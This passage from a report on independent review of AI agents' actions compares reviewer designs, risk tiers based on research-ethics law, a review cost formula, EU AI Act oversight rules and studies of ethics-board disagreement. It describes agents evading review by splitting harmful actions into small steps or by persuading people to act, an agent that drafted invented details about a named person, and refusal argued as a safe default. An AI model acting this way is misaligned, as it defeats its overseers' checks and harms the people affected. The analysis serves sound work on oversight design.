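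Affected communities would choose their own representatives. The university would pay them, perhaps $50 to $100 an hour, and give them access to independent lawyers. Sahoo and colleagues argue that people who live under surveillance know things about its harms that researchers and officials do not. They want those people's objections to be able to stop a project, but under the sample charter, the two community members would have to persuade three of their six colleagues to block anything.

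The arrangements for information and deadlines would also cause problems if a hospital copied them. When a defence agency offers a grant, the committee learns of the risks from a memo by the university's technology transfer or grants office, which works for the institution that would receive the money. If the committee does not decide within 30 days, the university may accept the grant, so anyone who wants the money gains from delay. Salfeld-Nebgen's hub instead refuses by default. Refusal is the safer default for an irreversible action, although it would let a slow committee block harmless work.

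Delay is the largest obstacle to using such a committee for agents. Sahoo and colleagues describe a delay of 30 to 60 days as modest in research that lasts for years. An agent that reorders hospital supplies every morning would be useless if each doubtful order took a month to review. The committee could instead approve classes of tasks, write the conditions that certifying institutions check, and hear appeals from people who think a faster reviewer got a decision wrong.

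Representation carries over well only where the people at risk form a recognisable group. Farm workers who handle pesticides near the hospital could choose someone to speak for them about its antidotes. Nobody can identify the future victims of a rare accidental poisoning in advance, so a toxicologist or a patients' organisation would have to speak for them.

The veto is also usefully narrow. It applies only to kinds of harm that the charter names in advance, and only on credible evidence. Without these limits, a committee might block whatever its members disliked. Sahoo and colleagues admit that hostile officials could still capture a veto body and use it to suppress inconvenient research. They also call for studies of real veto decisions, since their own case rests on historical parallels and a simple model.

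### Licensed verifiers of whole services

Some of the most detailed recent work on independence concerns organisations that would test AI services. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes licensed expert bodies that would assess whether an AI system meets set requirements. Each assessment would cover a defined service. At the hospital, that might be one version of the purchasing agent, as used by the pharmacy, with particular permissions and a particular person in charge. The finding would not apply to another hospital, and a new version of the underlying model would need a new assessment.

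Such a verifier would see much more than someone reviewing a single cancellation. It could ask the developer for test results and details of the training data, and the hospital for activity logs, complaints and records of past incidents. An arbitration body would settle disputes over access. If evidence was still missing, the verifier could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding evidence.

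It would have no veto. Kalkar and colleagues want the findings to be "evidence, not verdicts", which regulators, courts, insurers and buyers would use in their own decisions. The work is also slow. A verifier writes a plan, gathers evidence, runs tests, lets the company respond and may then test again. It might discover that the purchasing agent tends to treat low use as waste, if its tests included emergency drugs. But it would not review the cancellation when the agent drafted it.

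The funding scheme is the part most worth borrowing. Companies would have to pay into a common fund, and a separate administrator would choose the verifier and pay for completed work regardless of the findings. Verifiers could not sell advice to the companies they assess. Kalkar and colleagues want to avoid a repeat of what happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get a top rating for its securities could take them to another rating agency. Hospitals could pay for reviewers of agent actions in the same way, so that a reviewer who refused to approve a cancellation would not have to worry about losing a customer.

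Much of this system does not exist yet. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that there is no body to certify assessors, no common fund, and no settled set of validated methods. Leading AI companies release new models about every two months, so a finding can soon be out of date. In September 2026, California created an official status for verification organisations but did not require anyone to use them. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large AI developers from 2028, with a focus on catastrophic risks. Neither law would require a hospital to have its purchasing agent checked.

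### Procedure borrowed from administrative law

Legislatures give power to public agencies that know more than they do, and then have to keep those agencies to their purpose. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), Nicholas Caputo argues that the law developed for this problem can guide people who use AI systems to help govern AI, for example to propose when a company should run safety tests. He is not writing about the approval of single actions, but a hospital that relied on an agent or an automated reviewer would face a similar difficulty, because it would be supervising something that might know more than its supervisors.

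Under US law, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a major question. Caputo suggests that people limit what they delegate to AI in the same way and keep some decisions for themselves. By that standard, "stop paying for unused stock" is too loose an instruction. The hospital could also require that a person make every decision to drop an emergency drug.

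The duty to give reasons helps when the supervisor is not an expert. A court often cannot tell whether an agency has set the right limit for a chemical, but it can check whether the agency considered all the evidence in the record and gave its true reasons, not a justification it made up later. A hospital board member who knows no toxicology could check a reviewer's approval the same way, and would see a problem if the written reasons covered the saving but left out any mention of poisoned patients.

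An AI reviewer's written reasons may not be what produced its decision. Human officials can also hide their motives, and Caputo thinks tools for examining a model's internal workings and monitoring its reasoning could eventually give supervisors more assurance than they get from people. Until such tools are reliable, supervisors who read the stated reasons are more likely to catch a careless approval than a dishonest one.

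Administrative law also gives affected people a chance to speak. US agencies usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it, and people have procedural rights when an agency decides their own case. Caputo values this partly because local people often know things that the agency does not. In the Matplotlib case, the agent's draft named Scott Shambaugh, so a reviewer could have sent it to him, and he could have pointed out the invented details before anyone else read them. Notice would help less with future poisoning patients, whom nobody can contact. It could also do harm, for example if an agent were about to report a suspected fraud and the reviewer warned the suspect.

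People affected by today's agents may struggle to find any such route. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, including 46 research papers. Forty clearly described how the agent uses its tools, and 37 clearly described monitoring records. Only four clearly described an independent check on results, and only one clearly described a way to challenge an action. The sample is not representative, because Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail. Companies may also have controls that they do not publish, but these are of little use to outsiders who want to complain.

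Caputo presents his analysis as preliminary and says that administrative law does not fit AI governance in many respects. He leaves the exact rules for delegation to later work. The procedure also needs a reviewer, whose strengths and faults would affect how well it works.

### The designs compared

The table rates each design as its proponents describe it. Experiments on how much authority to give a reviewer are a separate matter.

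| Design | Independence from the principal | Speed | Competence | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh instance of an AI model | Low if the operator writes its questions and can switch it off | Seconds or minutes | Wide general knowledge, little local context, and a poor record of finding planted errors | Strong only if software holds the action and the user cannot override a refusal |
| Institutions that certify facts | High if they are separate and keep their own signing keys | Seconds for databases, longer for people | High on the listed facts, none on anything else | Strong, because the agent cannot act without the hub |
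| Committee with affected people | Moderate, because many members work for the institution | Up to 30 days | Broad, with direct knowledge of some harms | A strong veto, but in some cases a missed deadline counts as permission |
| Licensed verifiers | High if a common fund pays them | Too slow for single actions | Specialist, with methods still immature | None, unless a regulator, court or buyer acts on the findings |
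| Administrative procedure | Depends on the reviewer | Adds time for reasons and a hearing | Adds what affected people know | Depends on who can overturn the decision |

No design does well on every criterion. The fast ones either are limited to the questions on a list or handle context poorly, and the ones that draw on wide knowledge take too long to review a single action. A workable scheme would probably combine them. A committee could write the conditions, software could check each action against them within seconds, and an expert paid from a common fund could judge the few actions that the conditions did not settle.

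### Two of the designs at the pharmacy

Suppose the agent has drafted its cancellation of the antidote order, and the hospital's software prompts a fresh instance of a model to name the worst possible side effect. If the draft names the drug, the instance would probably answer that a poisoned patient could die. Other instances then estimate the chance of such a death in the coming year. They may put it well below one percent, because the hospital has not used the drug for years and a neighbouring hospital might lend some.

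The outcome now depends on the hospital's thresholds. If the software sends a plan to a person only when the harm is both severe and likely, the cancellation goes through. If it sends every plan that could plausibly kill someone, it stops the cancellation, along with many harmless changes to other drug orders. If that person is the pharmacy manager, the reviewer has a stake in the decision, so the hospital would still need someone else to rule on the danger, even though the fresh instance would have found it.

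Now suppose the hospital uses certified facts. Before anyone can cancel a standing drug order, the hub requires the regional poison centre to attest that either the drug is not an emergency antidote or another hospital within half an hour's drive has enough of it. If the drug is an antidote and no hospital that close has enough, the order stays in place, whatever the manager argues and however the agent describes the saving.

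The condition about neighbours can fail even if every attestation is true. Suppose two hospitals have similar agents. On Monday, the poison centre certifies that the second hospital has the antidote, and the first cancels its order. On Tuesday, the second hospital's agent makes the same request. The first hospital's old vials have not expired yet, so the centre certifies that the first hospital has enough, and the second cancels too. A year later, neither has any. The centre could prevent this by recording which hospitals rely on which, and refusing to certify a cancellation at a hospital that another one depends on. But the centre would have to anticipate the problem, or have a toxicologist review the second request and ask why both hospitals were cancelling orders for the same drug.

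## Matching the level of review to the level of risk

A hospital cannot have a toxicologist read every order that its agent wants to cancel. A scheme that combines fast and slow reviewers therefore needs review tiers, which are levels of scrutiny based on an action's risk. US research law already sorts studies into tiers, and its rules are a reasonable starting point.

### How research law sorts studies

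US rules divide research on human subjects into three groups. Most of the rules don't apply to exempt studies. The chair of the research ethics board or one or more experienced members review expedited studies, and the full board meets to review the rest.

The Code of Federal Regulations lists the activities in the exempt group, including comparisons of ordinary teaching methods, taste tests of wholesome food, anonymous surveys, and brief, harmless experiments in which consenting adults play an online game or divide a small sum of money. A survey that records people's names can still be exempt if a leak would not expose them to legal trouble or hurt their finances, job prospects or reputation. The exemptions mostly do not cover research on prisoners, so a questionnaire that is exempt when given to office workers may need a board's approval when given to prisoners.

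Whether a study gets expedited or full review depends mainly on whether it poses more than "minimal risk". Risk is minimal if the probability and magnitude of the expected harm or discomfort are no greater than those people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The definition does not specify whose daily life counts, and a miner ordinarily faces much larger risks than an office worker.

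HHS publishes a list of the kinds of research eligible for expedited review and must reconsider it at least every eight years. A study on the list qualifies unless the reviewer finds that it carries more than minimal risk, in which case the board must record the reviewer's reasons. Minor changes to approved studies are also eligible. An expedited reviewer may approve a study or require changes, but only the full board can reject it.

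### Tiers for agent actions

The minimal risk test concerns harm to the subjects of one study, so it needs changes before it can apply to agents. An agent's action could count as minimal risk if harm to anyone were no more likely or severe than in the routine work an employee does without asking permission. Reordering bandages, for example, would pass. Five properties can help sort the other actions: severity, reversibility, who bears the harm, novelty and scale.

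Severity should mean the worst plausible harm rather than the average, because cancelling an unused drug does almost no harm on average, even when the drug is an antidote. As the antidote order showed, reversibility depends on whether anyone would notice a mistake in time to undo it. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, recommends that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval first.

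It matters who bears the harm, because they may not have consented to it. Novelty matters because a long record of similar actions is the best evidence of how often they go wrong. An agent that has cancelled five hundred orders for office supplies may have no record of cancelling orders for emergency drugs. Scale covers both one action that affects many people, such as an email to 40,000 patients, and one mistake that copies of the same agent repeat at many hospitals.

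Scoring each property and adding up the points would be a mistake, because a good score for novelty could offset a possible death. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes software called AgentBound that avoids this problem. Three separate sets of rules each return "permit", "review" or "deny", and the software applies the strictest result. But if the strictest of the five properties always decided the tier, a panel would have to review the agent's first order for a new brand of gauze. In the table below, the first three properties set the tier, and an action that is new or very large in scale moves up one tier.

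| Tier | Research counterpart | Possible harm | Review | Pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | Exempt | Minor, or moderate harm to the principal that someone would notice in time to undo | None beforehand, but someone checks a sample of the log | Reordering bandages |
| Single reviewer | Expedited | Any other moderate harm, or severe harm to the principal alone | One automated or human reviewer, within minutes | Cancelling a common painkiller that has substitutes |
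| Panel | Full board | Severe harm to third parties | Informed people with no stake in the action, who have a binding veto | Cancelling the antidote order |

The review tier should depend on an action's effect, not on the tool the agent uses. Shavit and colleagues warn that an agent barred from an action could email someone and persuade them to do it. If the pharmacy's agent emailed the supplier asking it to close the antidote account, a rule that classified all email as routine would classify the cancellation as routine too.

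An organisation also has to know what its agent can do before it can sort the agent's actions by risk. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the basic compliance task for a company that provides an agent is to make an exhaustive list of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The organisation could use the same list to assign review tiers.

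### What a review is worth

A stricter review usually catches more harm but costs more. The expected net value of reviewing one action, compared with letting it run without review, is

*p*·*d*·*L* − *c* − (1 − *p*)(*f*·*B* + *D*)

Here *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *d* is the detection rate (the share of harmful actions that the reviewer blocks), *L* is the loss that a harmful action would cause, and *c* is the reviewer's own cost. The first term is the loss that the review is expected to prevent. The last term covers harmless actions. The reviewer wrongly stops a share *f* of them, losing the benefit *B* of each, and the loss from delay, *D*, applies to all of them.

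The following numbers are invented. Suppose 2 percent of actions of a certain kind are harmful, and each harmless one brings $2,000 in benefit. An automated reviewer blocks 80 percent of harmful actions and 2 percent of harmless ones, costs 10 cents and causes no delay. A panel blocks 95 percent of harmful actions and 5 percent of harmless ones, costs $900 and causes a delay that costs another $400.

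If a harmful action would cost $500,000, the panel prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.95 × $500,000, or $9,500. Subtracting its $900 fee and the cost of false blocks and delay, which is 0.98 × (0.05 × $2,000 + $400), or $490, leaves a net benefit of $8,110. The automated reviewer prevents an expected loss of $8,000 and costs about $39, nearly all of it from false blocks, for a net benefit of about $7,961.

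| Loss from a harmful action | Net value of automated review | Net value of panel review |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $761 | −$440 |
| $500,000 | $7,961 | $8,110 |

The panel is slightly better than the automated reviewer for the larger loss, but worse than no review for the smaller one. It pays for itself when the loss is above about $73,000 and beats the automated reviewer above about $450,000. Most of its cost comes from the fee and the delay. If the hospital could halve both, the panel would beat the automated reviewer above about $235,000.

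The formula can also be used to compare ways of combining the two reviewers, if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose a hospital copied the expedited procedure, so that the panel saw only the actions the automated reviewer flagged, and only the panel could refuse an action. At a loss of $500,000, this arrangement would be worth $7,558 per action, less than the automated reviewer alone, because both reviewers would have to catch the harm to prevent it. If the automated reviewer could refuse actions itself and the panel reviewed everything it passed, the value would be $8,513.

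The research rule protects investigators from a hasty refusal by one person. That makes sense for low-risk studies, but not for the most dangerous agent actions. For those, a single reviewer should be able to refuse, and only the panel should be able to approve.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. Suppose the principal would pay only a tenth of a $500,000 loss and strangers would bear the rest. An honest principal who did the arithmetic correctly, but counted only their own $50,000, would see the panel as a waste of $440 and choose the weaker review.

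The chance of harm is also uncertain, and small differences in it can change which reviewer is better. At a loss of $500,000, the panel is better only if more than about 1.8 percent of actions are harmful. Nobody could estimate the risk of a rare action that precisely, so it helps to try a range of values. If the true figure is 0.2 percent, the panel costs about $1,200 more per action, on average, than automated review. If it is 10 percent, automated review costs about $6,200 more than the panel. Someone who thought both figures equally plausible should choose the panel.

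A reviewer may detect some kinds of harm much more often than others, which a single detection rate doesn't show. If the automated reviewer caught only 13 percent of harmful actions, as Song's fresh reviewers did with errors of context in documents and code, the panel would become the better choice once the possible loss reached about $82,000. A payment and an antidote may therefore need different reviewers, even when the possible losses are equal.

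Detection may also get worse as the number of reviews grows. Shavit and colleagues point out that a user who has to approve many decisions must review each one quickly, and they worry that approval will become a rubber stamp. Costs also grow with the number of reviews, so the share of actions that a scheme escalates in practice matters a great deal. An agent that took 10,000 actions a day and sent 1 percent of them to the panel would run up $90,000 in daily fees.

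Finally, the formula assigns a dollar value to every harm, including a death. A one in 10,000 chance of losing $5 million counts the same as a one in ten chance of losing $5,000. A hospital could reasonably decide that certain harms need a panel regardless of the calculated risk. The formula is more useful for sorting the many actions whose worst result is a financial loss.

### Who assigns the tier

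Letting the principal choose the tier would bring back the conflict of interest that outside review is meant to remove. Research institutions have the same problem with exempt studies, since an investigator who declares a study exempt avoids review by the ethics board. HHS's *Exempt research determination* explains that the regulations do not forbid investigators from making this decision, but recommends that they not have the authority to make it alone.

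Checking every claim of exemption takes time. According to Ohio State's *Exempt research*, a decision typically takes about three weeks. The University of Oregon's *Exempt Review Changes* describes a process in which investigators assess their own studies and the research compliance office verifies the result. For some categories, HHS suggests a quicker method in which an investigator answers a yes-or-no checklist, files it and starts work at once. HHS also recommends that the record show which exemption applied, so that an auditor can check it later.

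A checklist suits agents well, because software can complete one in a second if the answers are in a database. The questions should be about facts, such as whether a drug is on the poison centre's emergency list, because a question like "Is this action risky?" leaves the judgment to whoever answers. Someone other than the principal should write the questions, and auditors should check a random sample of the actions assigned to the lowest tier. That way, the pharmacy manager could set the agent's task without also deciding how closely it is reviewed.

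Kaul and colleagues give part of the job of matching review to risk to the website or service that receives the action. Under AgentBound, the service declares how risky its actions are, who can see them and whether anyone can reverse them. These declarations form one set of rules. The other two come from the permissions the principal has granted and from a signed statement of how the principal wants the agent to behave. A person's later approval can satisfy a requirement for review, but it cannot authorize an action that the permissions forbid.

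The receiving service often knows best whether an action can be undone, as a bank knows which transfers it can recall. But it may not know the action's consequences. A drug supplier, for example, knows only that it can restart a standing order, not that the hospital has the last vials in the region. A service may also have reasons to understate the risk, as a shop would if stricter reviews reduced its sales. A service's declaration should therefore be able to raise an action's review tier but not lower it.

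### Harmful plans made of harmless steps

Splitting a harmful goal into small steps, as in the opioid example, also defeats tiers based on the size of a single action. If an agent splits a harmful $500,000 transfer into twenty transfers of $25,000, panel review of each one has a net value of −$915 with the invented numbers. A rule based on the formula would send none of them to the panel, and the whole sum would leave the account. The agent might split the payment without intending to evade review, for example because the bank limits the size of each transfer.

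Assigning a tier to the whole plan is part of the answer. At Ohio State, a study that includes both exempt and non-exempt activities cannot be exempt, so an investigator cannot hide a risky procedure among harmless questionnaires. An agent's plan could likewise take the tier of its riskiest step. This would not help with the twenty transfers, since no single transfer is risky enough to raise the plan's tier.

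Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take on its own. In the simplest version, if experience shows that every sequence of up to nine actions is very safe, the agent may take ten in a row. The limit then grows with the safety record. The main advantage of this method is that software can count an agent's actions without observing their effects on the world.

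However, the number of steps is a crude measure of danger. Osogami is mainly concerned with catastrophes that very capable agents might cause through long plans, and assumes that each action is harmless under normal conditions because developers can easily identify and exclude the harmful ones. Cancelling the antidote order is a counterexample, since it looks routine but is enough to cause the harm by itself. A ten-step limit would not stop the cancellation, but could interrupt an agent doing something harmless, such as reordering eleven kinds of bandage.

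Running totals, like the count of opioid prescriptions described earlier, suit most business actions better. The tier could depend on the total money sent to one recipient or the number of emergency drugs cancelled in a region, provided the total covered all the agents involved. Such limits are still rare. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources on how agents get permission to act, lists limits on accumulated actions as one of the two main unsolved problems.

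### Urgent actions, expired approvals and silence

Some actions are too urgent to wait for a panel, which the formula represents as a high cost of delay. If waiting costs $20,000 instead of $400, panel review pays for itself only when the possible loss is above about $1.1 million. But a general exception for urgent actions would be easy to abuse, because an attacker can make almost any request sound urgent.

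The research exception for immediate hazards to a subject is much narrower. A similar rule would let an agent act before review only to reduce a danger, and only by taking a reversible step. The agent could freeze a suspicious payment or set aside a recalled batch of drugs, and a reviewer would look at the decision afterwards. It could not send money to a new account without prior review, even if a message warned that a deal was about to collapse.

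Approvals should also expire, because the facts behind them change. HHS's *Guidance on continuing review* (2010) predates the current rules, but HHS still regards it as reflecting its general thinking. Under this guidance, approval lapses automatically if the board has not renewed it by the end date. There is no grace period, even if the investigator sent the papers on time and the board was slow. After a lapse, no new subjects may join the study, and those already enrolled may continue only if that is in their best interests, for example because stopping a treatment would put them at risk. The investigator may make that judgment at first, but should ask the board to confirm it as soon as possible.

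Renewal takes less work than the first approval because the board presumes that the study still meets the requirements and looks for new information that would change its mind. An agent's permission to cancel a class of orders could be renewed the same way. Shavit and colleagues suggest that agents could periodically "time out" until a person reviews and reauthorises them. For the pharmacy, an event may be a better trigger than a date. For example, an approval that relied on a neighbouring hospital's stock should end when that stock runs low.

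Under the HHS guidance, research must stop if the board doesn't renew its approval before it lapses. The same default for agent actions, which the hub uses, would let a slow reviewer block harmless work without giving reasons. HHS recommends that boards document why an approval lapsed and consider whether repeated lapses, including those the board caused, amount to noncompliance that they must report. A reviewer of agent actions should have to account for unanswered requests in the same way.

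Treating an unanswered request as a refusal is safe only when doing nothing is safe. If the agent asks to cancel the antidote order, the standing order continues while the request is pending, and patients are no worse off. If the agent asks to replace vials that are about to expire, an unanswered request could leave the hospital without the drug. Requests of the second kind should pass to another reviewer after a fixed time.

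Work that doesn't depend on the outcome of a review can continue while the review is pending. In one of the guidance's examples, a board renews a study on condition that the investigator changes the consent form, and forbids new enrolment until the chair has checked the new version. Research with the existing subjects continues in the meantime. Similarly, the pharmacy's software could hold the antidote cancellation and any step that depends on it, such as giving the drug's shelf space to another product, while it continues to order bandages.

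The software would need to track which steps depend on which. It would also need to treat any workaround as a new action, because an agent that still has a savings target might respond to the delay by cancelling a different antidote.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act also matches duties to risk, but it sorts whole AI systems, mostly by their intended purpose. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

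Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance from features such as their faces. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

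This is a rare law that requires two people to approve an AI system's output before anyone acts on it, and they must check it separately. If each checker catches 80 percent of false matches and they work independently, only 4 percent get past both, compared with 20 percent if the second simply trusts the first. But both checkers can work for the organisation that wants to act on the match, so the rule doesn't require either of them to be disinterested.

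These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026) gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Biometric systems are in the first group, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms. The original date was 2 August 2026. According to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance harder than expected. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest were unfinished.

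The Act does not define "agent", and Nannini and colleagues found that the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026. In their analysis, an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but one that processes invoices and triggers payments is high-risk only if it also does something on the high-risk list, such as assessing people's creditworthiness.

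The pharmacy's purchasing agent is closer to the invoice agent. It could also count as high-risk if it were a safety component of a regulated product, but the amending law excludes systems intended only for purposes such as service efficiency or automation. Article 14 would therefore probably not require a hospital in the EU to have anyone oversee the agent, even after 2028, although laws on hospitals and medicines might still require the hospital to stock the antidote.

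## Studies in which several boards reviewed the same proposal

Review tiers determine how closely someone examines an action, but two reviewers at the same tier may still reach different decisions. Researchers have tested how often ethics boards disagree by sending the same proposal to several boards and comparing the results.

Boards can disagree about the verdict, the changes they require before approving, or their reasons. Disagreement about the verdict affects whether a study happens, while disagreement about changes may only require the researcher to do some rewriting. Disagreement about reasons is harder to see because boards can reach the same verdict for different reasons.

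### England's shared cases

England has 67 research ethics committees under one body, the Health Research Authority (HRA). A few times a year, the HRA runs a "Shared Ethical Debate", in which it sends around 20 committees a real application that has already been through ethics review. Each committee reviews the application at a meeting and returns its minutes. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed the minutes from two of these exercises. In one, 15 committees reviewed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. In the other, 20 committees reviewed a study of "safer sleep boxes" for newborn babies who share a bed with their parents.

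Trace and Kolstoe sorted the committees' comments into themes, such as the safety of the box or the clarity of the insurance details. They called a theme a "top theme" if more than half the committees raised it. A committee's consistency score is the fraction of the themes it raised that were top themes.

The herbal medicine committees raised 130 themes between them, of which eight were top themes, and their average score was 0.23. So more than three quarters of the themes a typical committee raised were ones that most of the others did not mention. The sleep box committees raised 87 themes, of which 14 were top themes, and their average score was 0.35. This average is slightly high, because the top themes include four that exactly half the committees raised.

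The score measures how closely a committee keeps to common concerns, not how well it reviews. One herbal medicine committee raised seven of the eight top themes along with 30 others, and scored 0.19. Another raised nine themes, including four of the top eight, and scored 0.44. The second committee missed half of the most common concerns but scored higher because it raised far fewer other themes. A committee would also lower its score by raising a fatal flaw that no other committee had noticed.

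### A trial in disguise

The committees in a Shared Ethical Debate know that it is an exercise, and they cannot question the researchers. *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (Gale, Hyde and Modi, 2016) avoided both problems with a "mystery shopper" design. With the HRA's help, the researchers sent the same trial to 12 committees, whose members believed it was an ordinary application. The researchers attended some meetings, answered written questions and gave every committee the same information.

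The trial would compare stopping milk feeds with continuing them while premature babies received a blood transfusion. Doctors already did both, and nobody knew which was safer. To recruit enough babies, the researchers proposed a two-page information sheet and opt-out consent, under which a baby would join the trial unless the parents objected.

Nine committees approved the trial and three refused it, all three because of the opt-out consent. The six committees with expertise in research involving children also disagreed, with five approving the trial and one refusing it. Only 27 of the 88 committees the HRA approached had agreed to take part in such a test, so the 12 may not be typical.

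Trace and Kolstoe also applied their score to these minutes. The table adds a simpler measure calculated from the verdicts, the chance that two committees picked at random from the same exercise reached the same verdict. A provisional opinion means the committee wants changes or answers before it makes a final decision.

| Proposal | Committees | Verdicts | Chance that two agreed | Average consistency score |
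|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbal medicine | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 refusals | 49% | 0.23 |
| Sleep boxes | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 refusals | 61% | 0.35 |
| Feeding during transfusions | 12 | 9 approvals, 3 refusals | 59% | 0.32 |

The first two rows probably overstate disagreement about the verdict, since a conversation with the researchers might have turned some refusals into approvals. In the disguised trial, 11 committees asked for written answers, and nine of them then approved it. The herbal medicine trial came out lowest on both measures, and Trace and Kolstoe think its contentious subject was the likely cause. Three proposals are too few to establish a pattern, but if this one holds more widely, reviewers will disagree most about difficult cases, which are the ones a scheme for AI agents would send them.

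### Different changes and different reasons

Eleven of the 12 committees that approved the feeding trial still asked for changes to its documents, but their requests differed. The number of documents they wanted changed ranged from one to seven, and the researchers' replies ranged from 164 to 5,227 words. One committee asked for a card that would tell parents their baby was in the trial and how to withdraw. Another wanted a form for parents to keep, and a third wanted the consent discussion written up in the paper notes. Some requests conflicted. One committee found the two-page information sheet rather long and complex, while another wanted it rewritten to make sure it covered everything in the national guidance.

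Studies that run at many sites show the same thing without an experiment, because each site's board often reviews the same protocol. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* describes PARITY, an international study in lower- and middle-income countries. Boards at 44 of 60 sites agreed to waive consent, and about a third of sites also needed a legal review. Boards waived consent at 82 percent of the sites that took part but only 47 percent of those that did not, so the boards' requirements may have affected which sites took part. In an American network for research on HIV in adolescents, 11 sites shared one protocol, and their boards assessed its risks and benefits differently, according to *Global Health Perspectives on Race in Research*.

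Even the three committees that refused the feeding trial over its opt-out consent gave different reasons. One accepted that opt-out consent could be justified in some studies but not in this one. Another thought the researchers should ask parents if there was time. The third did not recognise opt-out consent as consent, and added that written forms would protect the researchers if parents later took action against them. A researcher could try to meet the first objection with better evidence about this trial, but the third objection would rule out every trial that used opt-out consent.

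Committees in the sleep box exercise disagreed about whether including vulnerable young mothers was a fault or a necessary part of the research. The minutes often gave no usable reason, and Trace and Kolstoe could not tell from them why committees that had held similar discussions reached different verdicts. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that written reasons will let a non-expert supervise a reviewer.

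### Animal experiments reviewed twice

The largest such study covered animal research, which US institutions send to a separate kind of committee. *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research* (Plous and Herzog, 2001) recruited a random sample of 50 of these committees. Each supplied three protocols it had recently reviewed, and another committee then reviewed them without knowing whose they were. Across the 150 protocols, the first and second decisions were statistically unrelated. Agreement was no better than chance even for painful or terminal experiments, according to a passage from the study quoted in *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research*.

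In a lecture, PBS Wisconsin's *The Animal Research Controversy*, Herzog said that the second committee's decision differed from the first's 79 percent of the time. The second committees rejected 17 protocols, 16 of which the first committees had approved. Since 17 rejections are a small part of 150 decisions, most of the disagreement must have been about something short of rejection, such as whether to approve a protocol as written or only with changes.

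Some of the gap may come from loyalty rather than random inconsistency, because the first committee was judging its own colleagues and the second strangers. *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen, Goodman and Chandna, 2012) reports that the committees had approved 98 percent of their own protocols and rated them more highly than outsiders did. Goodman and Chandna worked for PETA, an organisation that campaigns against animal experiments, but the approval of 16 of the 17 rejected protocols also suggests loyalty.

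Members of the second committees also disagreed with each other about the quality of the research design, the clarity of the proposal and its scientific value. They agreed only about how much pain the animals would feel. Varga (2013), in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, points out that pain was the only item for which they had detailed written criteria. She also describes an earlier study in which Rebecca Dresser sent four invented protocols to 32 US committees. The committees generally agreed that the researchers should do more to reduce pain and distress, but agreed less about how to judge whether the experiments were justified.

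This suggests that detailed criteria help, and it supports breaking part of a review into factual questions. But detailed criteria don't guarantee that reviewers will agree. Herzog asked three members of his own university's committee to assign a study that took blood from wild sparrows to one of three official pain categories, and each chose a different one.

Newer research has done little to update these results. *How animal ethics committees make decisions* (Milford, De Clercq and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies published since 2012, all of which relied on documents, transcripts of discussions or committee members' self-reports. The best direct test of whether two animal research committees would reach the same decision is 25 years old.

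### Why agreement is not enough

Reviewers can agree often without any skill at telling good proposals from bad ones. If two committees each approve 98 percent of proposals and reject the rest at random, they will reach the same decision about 96 percent of the time. A high approval rate can therefore make a weak review look reliable, so comparing agreement with what chance would produce is more informative than the raw rate of agreement.

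Several boards can also miss the same problem. Herzog's lecture describes how 23 university boards approved a trial that gave premature babies different levels of oxygen. Babies on the higher level were more likely to develop eye disease and blindness, and those on the lower level were more likely to die. A federal office later found problems with the consent forms the boards had approved. By Herzog's account, the forms did not warn parents that taking part could harm their children.

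The regulator's complaint concerned what the parents knew, so it did not settle whether the trial was a mistake. Gale and colleagues note that babies in both groups died less often than similar babies outside the trial, though this comparison may be misleading because the families who joined could have differed in other ways. A board could be right about the babies' welfare and wrong about what the parents knew, or the reverse, and counting votes would not show whether it was right about either.

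To measure a reviewer's accuracy, researchers need proposals with known faults or a record of what happened after approval. Agreement is still a useful check, because if two reviewers give opposite answers about the same action on the same facts, at least one is probably wrong, unless both answers are reasonable.

### Local facts and moral disagreement

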